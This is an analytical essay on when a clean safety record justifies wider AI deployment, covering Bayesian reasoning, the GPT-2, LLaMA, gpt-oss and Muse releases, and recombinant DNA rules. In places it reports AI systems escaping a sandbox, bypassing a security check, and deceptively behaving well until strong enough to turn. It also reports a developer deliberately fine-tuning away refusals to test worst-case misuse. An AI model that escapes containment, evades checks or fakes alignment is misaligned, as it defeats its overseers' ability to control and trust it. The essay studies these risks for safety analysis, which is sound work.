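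An accident-free record can become weaker evidence of safety when models become more capable, even if their access stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The new model often kept looking for a way out, and at least once found one. The earlier models' record did little to show that the sandbox was secure, because they had hardly tried to escape.

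### When both hypotheses predict the same record

Under Bayes' rule, someone comparing two hypotheses should multiply the odds they gave before seeing the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the odds don't change.

Suppose a developer is considering three hypotheses about its AI systems and then sees 1,000 clean trials of the current one.

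| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of 1,000 clean trials | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at every level of capability | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| Safe only below a level that no system has reached | 40% | 1 | 50% |
| Already fails in 1% of trials | 20% | 0.00004 | 0.001% |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer has gone from 80% sure to almost certain that the current system doesn't fail 1% of the time. But the odds between "safe at every level" and "safe only below some level" are still even, because a clean record was equally likely under both. The developer's belief that a more capable system would be dangerous has risen from 40% to 50%. It would be a mistake to treat the trials as a reason to trust a much more capable system, even though the developer is right about the current one.

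This example is a bit unfair to developers, because it assumes that the danger begins at a level nobody has reached. Nobody knows where it would begin, and each more capable system that behaves well rules out one possible starting point. Suppose capability increases in ten steps. A developer thinks AI is equally likely to be always safe or to be dangerous from some step onwards, and that the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the ten. Five steps then pass without trouble. The probability of this was 100% if AI is always safe and 50% if it becomes dangerous at some step, so the developer's belief in a dangerous step falls from 50% to 33%.

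Good behaviour as systems become more capable is therefore real evidence. However, if there is a dangerous step, it must now be one of the remaining five. The chance that the very next step is the dangerous one has risen from 5% before the first step to nearly 7%. The developer should feel better about AI in general and slightly more nervous about its next release. (This depends on the assumption that every step is equally likely. If danger was more likely to begin early, the risk of the next step could fall.)

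To learn which hypothesis is right, the developer needs evidence that would look different under each one. It could test a more capable model in isolation before releasing it, or study why the current model behaves well and whether that reason will still hold for a stronger one.

### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society that draws the wrong lesson from a real improvement in safety. Driverless vehicles and military robots occasionally kill people by mistake, but these accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter. People conclude from this good data that AI becomes safer as it gets smarter.

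Researchers then develop a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, where its behavior keeps improving as they increase its intelligence. Anyone who still objects has to contend with a history of false alarms, excellent test results and a large industry with money at stake. The researchers let the AI out, with disastrous consequences.

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. The AI may have planned this, since an AI whose goals its developers would reject has a good reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. But the turn could also happen without a plan. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy might do useful work for years because that is the best way it knows to please the sponsor. It might then become clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain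 would make the sponsor happier.

If an AI is planning to turn against its developer, the developer's problem is worse than in the table above. A deceptive AI and an honest one both behave well in tests, but the deceptive one does so because it is being tested. Testing a more capable version in isolation may not help if that version can tell what the developer is doing.

The legal scholar John Danaher thinks Bostrom's reasoning proves too much. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares it to a reply that some religious philosophers, known as sceptical theists, give to the problem of evil. Critics of religion argue that some suffering seems pointless and so probably is, and that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists answer that humans understand too little of God's reasons to infer that suffering is pointless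 because it seems so. Danaher thinks Bostrom similarly rules out inferring that an AI is safe because it seems safe.

Danaher argues that if good behaviour is no evidence of good intentions, people should also suspect existing AI systems. Writing in the mid-2010s, he asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be biding its time. One response is that this suspicion is absurd, so the idea of a treacherous turn must be flawed. He compares the suspicion to doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't logically guarantee another. The other response is to accept the conclusion and stop AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he sees some reason to find the second more persuasive, because observations of an AI in an artificial test environment support only limited inferences.

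Danaher's objection applies to the claim that good behaviour could never count as evidence, but the worry about a treacherous turn doesn't require a claim that extreme. Nobody needed to suspect Watson, because people knew enough about how it worked to see that it very probably couldn't plan a deception. Good behaviour is also some evidence of honesty if a deceptive AI might give itself away. If it had a 30% chance of doing so during testing, a clean test should raise someone's confidence that the AI is honest from 50% to about 59%. As AIs become better at hiding their intentions, that chance shrinks and a clean test becomes weaker evidence.

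Danaher names the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as one of the leading critics of such doomsday arguments. Goertzel has argued that an AI would find it harder to fake human values than to have them. This is somewhat plausible because an AI that fakes them must work out what a well-meaning AI would do while also keeping track of its own goals. If training rewards the simplest way to behave well, it might tend to produce AIs that hold human values. But the extra effort of faking might be trivial for a very capable AI, and training could also produce slightly wrong values. Goertzel's argument doesn't apply to the AI that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain, because that AI wasn't faking its values.

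A case that OpenAI described in July 2026 is modestly encouraging. While getting around a security check, a model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so. Apparently, at least some AIs misbehave openly before they are good at hiding it, but we can't tell from this case how many others hide it successfully.

### Releasing systems in order to learn

Developers who favour iterative deployment can accept most of this and still think that releasing systems early is safest. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the argument on how the company expects AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work that people can. If AGI came in a sudden jump, developers could learn little about it from earlier systems. At best, they could practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they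 seemed to need. OpenAI says it used to think this way, and gives its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example.

OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and on that view the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Real use reveals kinds of misuse that nobody predicted, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Anthropic made a related argument when it first let its models operate computers, saying it was better to start while the models were less capable.

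Having learned from earlier deployments is a much better argument for taking more risk than "nothing went wrong last time", because the learning comes mostly from things that do go wrong. OpenAI, for example, first gave a limited number of its own staff access to its long-running model and monitored what the model did. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access on that basis.

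Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the release of GPT-2, objected to the company's account of its own history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported him as saying that the caution over GPT-2 had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump, and that the staged release was an early form of iterative deployment. He also thought the company's post was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern. This would reverse the burden of proof in the same way that Thiokol's engineers experienced on the night before the Challenger launch.

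Brundage's worry is reasonable, although OpenAI's post is more careful than his worry suggests. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and suggests that OpenAI could limit these to trusted users. The company had said in the earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It is hard to know when that shift has happened, and the 2025 post relies on OpenAI's safety framework to determine this, which the company writes and can revise.

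Iterative deployment works only if danger grows gradually. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases systems very often with minor changes between them, and that OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from its old ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that in ordinary engineering, a series of small improvements can lead to a very reliable product if each one stays in use long enough to build a convincing record. Even then, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part not designed to bear it. In large software systems, the next fix can eventually become as likely to make things worse as better.

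Danger can rise suddenly even when an AI's capability improves steadily. Suppose that breaking into a company's computers takes ten steps, and that an AI has the same chance of succeeding at each one. If it succeeds at a step half the time, it completes the break-in about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70% it completes about 3% of attempts, and at 90% about 35%. A developer watching only for successful break-ins would see almost none during most of the improvement, and then many. Measuring success at each step would give the developer much more warning.

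The failures also have to be survivable. Mowshowitz agrees that releasing models to learn from them is a good strategy for now, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He thinks a company can be far more aggressive with a model it hosts than with one whose weights it publishes, because hosting gives it better options if something goes wrong. Being very unsure whether a release is safe would be a poor reason to make one that nobody can undo. He also suspects that companies release models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety argument currently favors release largely by coincidence. If that is right, they may keep releasing models after the safety argument no longer holds.

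### How biologists relaxed their rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe that could escape from the laboratory. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists called for a worldwide pause in such experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with strict rules requiring containment measures such as special laboratories and weakened bacteria. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. This implied that the rules should be loosened if the estimate fell.

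But it was hard to estimate the risk without doing the experiments. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the meeting, later asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". *Trust in Science* describes a two-step solution in which scientists would first study the dangers under containment. This only partly worked. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time, wrote in his memoir of the controversy that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so "hobbled determination of the actual risks".

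NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976. They applied to the research that it funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. The relaxation followed quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1977 | NIH's advisory committee starts work on a revision |
| June 1977 | Scientists meet at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new information about the bacteria |
| September 1977 | NIH publishes the proposed revision |
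| January 1979 | The new guidelines exempt many experiments and reduce containment for others |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium |
| About 1982 | Little national oversight remains, and local institutions handle the rest |

The change of January 1980 mattered a lot, because about 80% of all studies used K-12, according to a Congressional Research Service (1982) briefing.

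The committee began the first revision about six months after the guidelines came out, so years without accidents could hardly have been the main reason for it. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the original rules had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease. Those experts thought it improbable that anyone could turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. The committee therefore lowered its estimate of the risk because it understood the bacterium better, and some of that knowledge already existed when the original rules were written.

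Dedicated safety experiments also seem to have played only a small part at first. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned the best-known one to test whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice. Opponents sued to stop them, and a court didn't reject the suit until March 1978, six months after NIH published its proposed revision. The experiment could therefore inform the later relaxation but not the 1977 proposal. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee revised the guidelines in light of data from the research itself. This suggests that the committee learned a good deal from ordinary experiments. The absence of accidents probably made each later relaxation easier to accept, but Fredrickson doesn't give it as a reason in his history.

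The scientists wanted to do their experiments, so they were not neutral judges, and Fredrickson describes the science as expanding "impatiently" within the rules. But NIH held public hearings, published the objections and added more non-scientists to the committee. Critics had more than a year to challenge the 1977 proposal before it took effect, and in some cases they got NIH to change the containment levels. Walters thought the research had turned out not to pose unique dangers, and that the caution had delayed it by two or three years at most. He still considered the caution prudent given what people knew in 1975.

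AI developers can't copy this reasoning directly. K-12 was much the same bacterium in 1980 as in 1975, so knowledge about it stayed relevant and applied to most of the research. An AI company replaces its model with a more capable one every few months and understands much less about why its models behave as they do. To make an equivalent argument, the company would have to explain why a model can't do a certain kind of harm, and the explanation would also have to hold for the next model. Companies can sometimes show that a weak model lacks the necessary skill, but a more capable model may have it.

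### Conditions for relying on a record

A record without accidents justifies wider access when the following are true:

- There were enough independent trials to put the failure rate below what people can tolerate, given how much they will use the system.
- The trials resembled the planned use, with the same model, the same permissions and similar users. If attackers will have a reason to target the system, the trials included people trying to attack it.
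- Someone looked for harm and had a good chance of finding it. A developer can measure this by planting failures and counting how many its monitors catch.
- The record would probably have looked different if the feared danger were real.
- If the developer turns out to be wrong, it will notice in time and can reverse the decision before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The tolerable failure rate depends on the alternative. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons make mistakes too. The tolerable rate also depends on how much damage one failure can do. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that a safety-critical program would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called upon. A plant that had to be safer than that needed separate protection.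 A developer of AI agents can similarly limit what an agent can reach, so that the agent doesn't need an extraordinary record to justify its use.

Suppose a company has run a coding agent in a sandbox for 30,000 sessions and found no harmful edits to customers' files. It then plants harmful edits to test its monitors, which catch half of them. By the formula for imperfect monitoring, the agent could be making up to one harmful edit in every 5,000 sessions. The company wants to offer the same agent, in the same sandbox, to similar customers who will run 300,000 sessions a year. The company should be prepared for as many as 60 harmful edits a year. If the customers keep backups and can repair each one in an hour, the record is a good reason to go ahead.

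If the company instead wants to connect the agent to its customers' live databases, it has no relevant trials, because the agent has never had that access. It could start with copies of the databases and try to trick the agent into deleting or leaking data. Then it could let a few customers' agents read the live data, and later change it, with backups and a way to cut off access. Each stage would produce a record relevant to the next, but the company would have to repeat much of this process if it switched to a more capable model.

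This approach fails when the next stage is irreversible, as with publishing a model's weights. A hosted model's record also reflects use with the developer's filters in place, not use of copies from which people have removed the refusals. Before publishing, the developer would need to remove the refusals itself, train the model further for the harmful tasks it is worried about, and test what the modified model can do. Even a reassuring result would cover only the methods available at the time, and people could keep modifying their copies for years.

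## What happened when model weights were released?

OpenAI ran much of that test in 2025, before publishing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Earlier releases were based on weaker evidence. Companies often justified publishing weights by arguing that other people could already build something similar, that openness makes AI safer, or that rivals would otherwise take the lead. They seldom gave the lack of reported harm from past releases as their main reason.

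### GPT-2, one size at a time

Besides fake news, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed impersonation, fake social media posts, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) as possible misuses. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data, and the training code. It called this an experiment and wrote that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build their own version, but expected that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss what to publish.

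So the precaution was meant to buy time. Over nine months OpenAI published four versions, which differed in their number of weights.

| 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A much smaller model that researchers could experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small version, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's text convincing, and detectors were unreliable |
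| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more convincing than the August version's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

The August release is the oddest because the new evidence suggested more danger. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from the model's samples. In the post announcing the new model, which was twice the size of the last one, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

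The same post estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing ones were in the low to mid 90s. For example, if 10 articles in 1,000 are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time will catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 real articles. In November OpenAI published its own detector, which caught about 95% of the largest model's text, and conceded that this wasn't good enough to use alone.

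OpenAI also said it had gone ahead with the November release, as originally planned, to provide "a test case of a full staged release process", a reason unrelated to danger. Staged release is supposed to leave room to stop, but here the wish to complete the stages became a reason to continue.

Comparing the largest model with the August version also made the final step look small. The May version had scored only 6.07 out of 10 in the credibility survey. If OpenAI had gone straight from that version to the largest, the increase would have been 0.84 instead of 0.19, and much harder to describe as small.

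By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. By November, other developers had published larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 gave little protection.

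The clean record probably made OpenAI more comfortable with the last step, but other people's ability to copy the model seems to have mattered more. OpenAI was already citing that ability in May, when the small version had been public for only three months.

### Did the 2019 warning discredit later ones?

Many researchers distrusted the warning from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to generate media hype. Others defended the decision, including The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the field could only make sustainable progress if developers considered how people might misuse what they release.

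Critics could then point to nine months without notable trouble, and OpenAI itself later cited GPT-2 as an example of a way of thinking it had abandoned. But the episode does not seem to have discredited warnings in general, because the largest companies became less willing to publish weights. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating. It then kept the weights of its main language models private for almost six years. By early 2023, Google and Microsoft were also keeping their newest models private.

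This doesn't prove that the companies believed the warnings, since a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had worked on GPT-2, seemed to believe them. Fortune (2023) quotes his prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI released gpt-oss a little over two years later, after he had left.

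OpenAI probably lost some credibility among researchers because of the warning, but there is little sign that this changed anyone's decision about a later model. The warning was also partly about where the technology was heading. GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water, so its harmlessness did not show what a model that wrote much better could do.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Staged release works only if the weights stay secret between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

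In February 2023, Meta, the company that owns Facebook, began taking requests from researchers to download the weights of its language model LLaMA. It approved requests case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta didn't deny the leak and stood by its approach. The company also appeared to be sending takedown requests on copyright grounds.

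The precaution depended on every recipient keeping the weights private. If a company sends a model to 1,000 researchers and each is 99.5% likely to keep it private, the chance that nobody leaks it is less than 1%.

*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge, 2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In June two American senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about their fears of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risk beforehand and how it was updating its policies now that anyone could get the model (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told his staff that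 Meta remained committed to open science.

Six weeks later, on July 18, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Meta, 2023). This ended the restriction to approved researchers about four and a half months after the leak had made it ineffective.

Meta defended the open release of Llama 2 by writing "we believe it's safer", because many developers could stress-test an open model and fix its problems quickly. It did not base this argument on LLaMA having leaked without causing harm. The argument is half right. More testers find more flaws, and researchers have learned a lot from models whose internals they could study. But if the flaw is that a model will help with fraud, fraudsters have no reason to install the repaired version.

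Strategy was probably a bigger cause of Meta's decision than apparent safety. Four months was a short time to learn anything about misuse, and nobody could watch the leaked copies. The leak had made restricting LLaMA pointless, but it didn't give Meta a reason to publish a better model. Meta's competitors sold access to closed models, and a free one could win over businesses and programmers who would otherwise have paid for them. Meta said it wanted to give startups and companies tools they couldn't build themselves.

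### How OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025, its staff deliberately trained the larger model to do harm. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), they did this because developers of open-weight models had usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker will modify the model before using it.

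The researchers imagined an attacker with real expertise, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could nevertheless not build such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

1. They gave the model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
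2. They made one version as capable as possible in biology, by training it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures.
3. They trained another version on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and the best open-weight models of the time. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold.

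| Compared with | Biology version | Hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Lower scores on every test with a measurable difference |
| Open-weight models | The best overall, though usually close to at least one rival | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at correcting laboratory procedures | No comparison |

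SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a single attack without hints. The special training barely improved the model's hacking. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on promising approaches too early.

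OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. It declined, for example, to give the model better supporting software in every test, because it expected little gain.

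This was much better evidence than nine months without visible misuse of GPT-2, because the researchers looked directly for the danger, and a model that could seriously help a novice build a weapon would probably have scored differently. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their supporting software was simple, and some benchmarks were too noisy to distinguish similar models.

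OpenAI's decision therefore looks like learning, in the sense that the company had new evidence and a threshold that could have stopped the release. The test can explain why OpenAI felt free to publish, but not why it wanted to after almost six years. The Centre for Future Generations lists some reasons a company might release a free model, including the hope of increasing demand for its other products. Chinese developers were also releasing strong open-weight models every few weeks, which probably played a part.

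### Small steps that add up

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models tested marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, which is a problem with this kind of test.

This happened during the gpt-oss assessment itself. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through, two other Chinese companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that, since they had advanced so far, gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in open models. Nothing about gpt-oss had become safer in the meantime. (The comparison was also unfair in the other direction. OpenAI had given its own model special training and left its rivals as they were, so it may have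 overstated how far ahead gpt-oss was.)

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone will use an open-weight model to carry out a serious attack. Developers agree to release a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current level, and every release raises it by the full tenth.

| Releases so far | Chance of an attack each year | Added by the latest release |
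|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – |
| 8 | 0.21% | 0.02 points |
| 16 | 0.46% | 0.04 points |
| 24 | 0.98% | 0.09 points |

Every release was within the rule's limit, but the risk is now almost ten times what it was at the start. The twenty-fourth release adds nearly as much as the initial risk, but it passes because earlier releases have made the total larger. A ceiling would prevent this. If the developers also agreed never to let the risk exceed 0.5%, they would have to reject the seventeenth release.

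Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open models to a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

Supporters of the marginal test can reasonably reply that holding back a model no more dangerous than one already available protects nobody and denies people its benefits. The total risk may be too high, but a developer can't lower it by withholding such a model. Defences may also improve between releases, partly because defenders use the same models, so the added risks may not sum as neatly as they do in the table. And if the benefits of each release exceed the risk it adds, the total benefits exceed the total added risk.

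The last point is correct, but only for developers who weigh the benefits against the added risk each time. Saying only that the added risk is small is a weaker claim, which a developer can make even about a release with hardly any benefits. The reply is also less convincing when several developers are about to publish. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models ready in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its release will make no difference, because the other company's model will be out anyway. Both then publish, and together they make a large difference that neither accepts responsibility for. Actual releases have been about this close together, with Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and gpt-oss all coming out within about a month.

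The marginal test is fair for a company well behind the best open models, but for one at or near the front, it works only with a ceiling on total risk. Other developers have to respect that ceiling too, because otherwise another developer will publish even if one company stops.

### Meta closes its weights and opens them again

Meta continued to release the weights of its best models until Llama 4 in April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and noted that the model had performed below expectations. In April 2026 Meta replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark and did not release the weights.

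That lasted four months, until Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, on August 10, 2026. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words on the same day. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his argument that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI, which he expects to account for a large share of AI use worldwide. He complained that foreign laboratories have an advantage because American ones face more restrictions on training data, and he thought restricting access to foreign open models would not be an effective solution. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) also presents the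 release as part of a case for American competitiveness. Ars Technica adds that Zuckerberg wanted to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

A good safety record can't easily explain this sequence. If three years of public Llama models had convinced Meta that open weights were safe, it had no safety reason to withhold them in April. If something had alarmed Meta by April, four months was a short time in which to be reassured. Meta may have thought Muse Glimmer was safe to publish because it was small, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to Muse Spark 1.2.

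Competition is a better explanation for the decision. In July Meta had released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, which Fortune (2026) reported still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one measure of coding ability. A company in that position may gain more from a widely used free model than from trying to sell a second-best one. This is an inference from the timing and from what Zuckerberg emphasized, and Meta may have run internal safety tests that also influenced the decision.

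Unlike early Llama models, Muse Glimmer is also designed to use tools reliably and work through tasks in many steps, so people who download it will often be setting up agents.

### What people gain from open weights

Open weights have benefits, including some for safety. Anyone can repeat OpenAI's malicious training on gpt-oss and check the company's results, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with o3. Independent researchers can also study a published model's internals, or test it years later when better methods exist.

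Running a model locally keeps data private, which matters especially in medicine. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as well as o3, and OpenAI hoped it would help in countries where cost and privacy limit what clinics can use. It fits on a single specialised chip, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs about as much memory as an ordinary laptop has. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Meta's model for similar reasons, such as being able to analyse private documents without paying for each use.

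People who adapt a model to their own language have a lot of room to improve it. On a test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b answered 85% of questions correctly in Portuguese and 62% in Yoruba.

Competition from open models benefits even people who never download one, because customers who can switch to a free model have some protection against a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a product. Open models also help with defence, since a company can use them to search its own software for security flaws without showing the code to anyone else. Attackers can run the same search on their targets' software, so this benefit depends on defenders finding and fixing the flaws first.

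The Centre for Future Generations found few studies of what open-weight AI in particular has contributed to the economy, though supporters sometimes cite large figures for these gains. The Centre had to infer the value from research on open-source software and open science. It also found more than 200,000 text-generating models on the website Hugging Face in 2025, which at least shows that people want them.

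Many of these gains don't require the most capable model. A clinic summarising its notes, or a student studying how models store facts, can usually manage with a year-old model. The most serious dangers, such as help with weapons or with breaking into well-defended systems, come mainly from the strongest models. Publishing smaller or older models while holding back the best ones would therefore keep a good part of the benefit with much less risk.

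### What people have done with them

OpenAI's researchers removed an open model's refusals with only modest adjustments, and people have done the same to many others. The Centre for Future Generations reports that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often fail to detect this.

OpenAI also tried a precaution that would survive such training. It filtered text about hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological material. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without these cuts. The filtering seems to have made little difference in this case, though stricter filtering may work better.

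A model without refusals is not harmful in itself. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 altered to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Novelists and security researchers also have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. The number of altered models is therefore much better evidence of how weak the safeguards are than of how many people use the models to hurt anyone.

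Actual misuse is harder to document. The clearest cases involve open-weight image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of children. Much of the public evidence on misuse of language models concerns hosted systems. OpenAI, for instance, has described how criminals and government-backed hackers used its models for phishing and other attacks. It could do so because it saw their requests. The developer of an open model can't see users' requests, and a phishing email doesn't show which model was used to write it.

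Ladish's prediction about LLaMA illustrates the problem. People have used language models to write spam and phishing messages since 2023, but they had both open and closed models available, and it is very difficult to work out how many of those messages would have existed without the leak.

The absence of catastrophic misuse that the Centre for Future Generations noted in 2025 is better evidence about large, visible disasters than about fraud, since people would probably investigate a disaster until they found the cause. It is also evidence only about the models of the time. There may have been no disasters because, as OpenAI's tests suggest, the best open models were not yet good enough to give a novice decisive help. If so, the lack of disasters is no reason to expect the same from stronger models. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach the High threshold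 if progress continued at the same rate.

### How far open models lag behind

The lag between closed and open models gives some warning time. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can restrict it, and everyone else can prepare before an equally capable open model appears.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink quickly. The estimate describes the era of the early Llama models and is too old to use for late 2026. The wide range still shows that an open model can be nearly level with closed ones at one kind of work and almost two years behind at another.

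Later releases suggest that the gap has at times been much smaller than 22 months. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini on several tests of reasoning and coding, less than four months after OpenAI released o4-mini. But o4-mini was not OpenAI's best model even when it was released. Muse Glimmer's published comparisons are with other open models of about the same size, so we can infer little from them about the gap in 2026.

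Benchmarks can also show almost no lag between closed and open-weight models without showing whether the open models are as dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its new closed model, Claude Opus 4, might pose a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 the same month, and by July Centre for Future Generations had cited combined benchmark results that put R1 ahead of Opus 4. Those benchmarks did not measure the ability that worried Anthropic, so R1 may still have been less dangerous. Without a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, the public had no good way to tell whether the warning time was a year or had already run out.

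## What happened when models were connected to the internet?

A developer can usually withdraw internet access, unlike published weights. When OpenAI gave a model access to the live web in an early experiment in December 2021, it also explained fairly clearly why it thought this was safe.

### WebGPT

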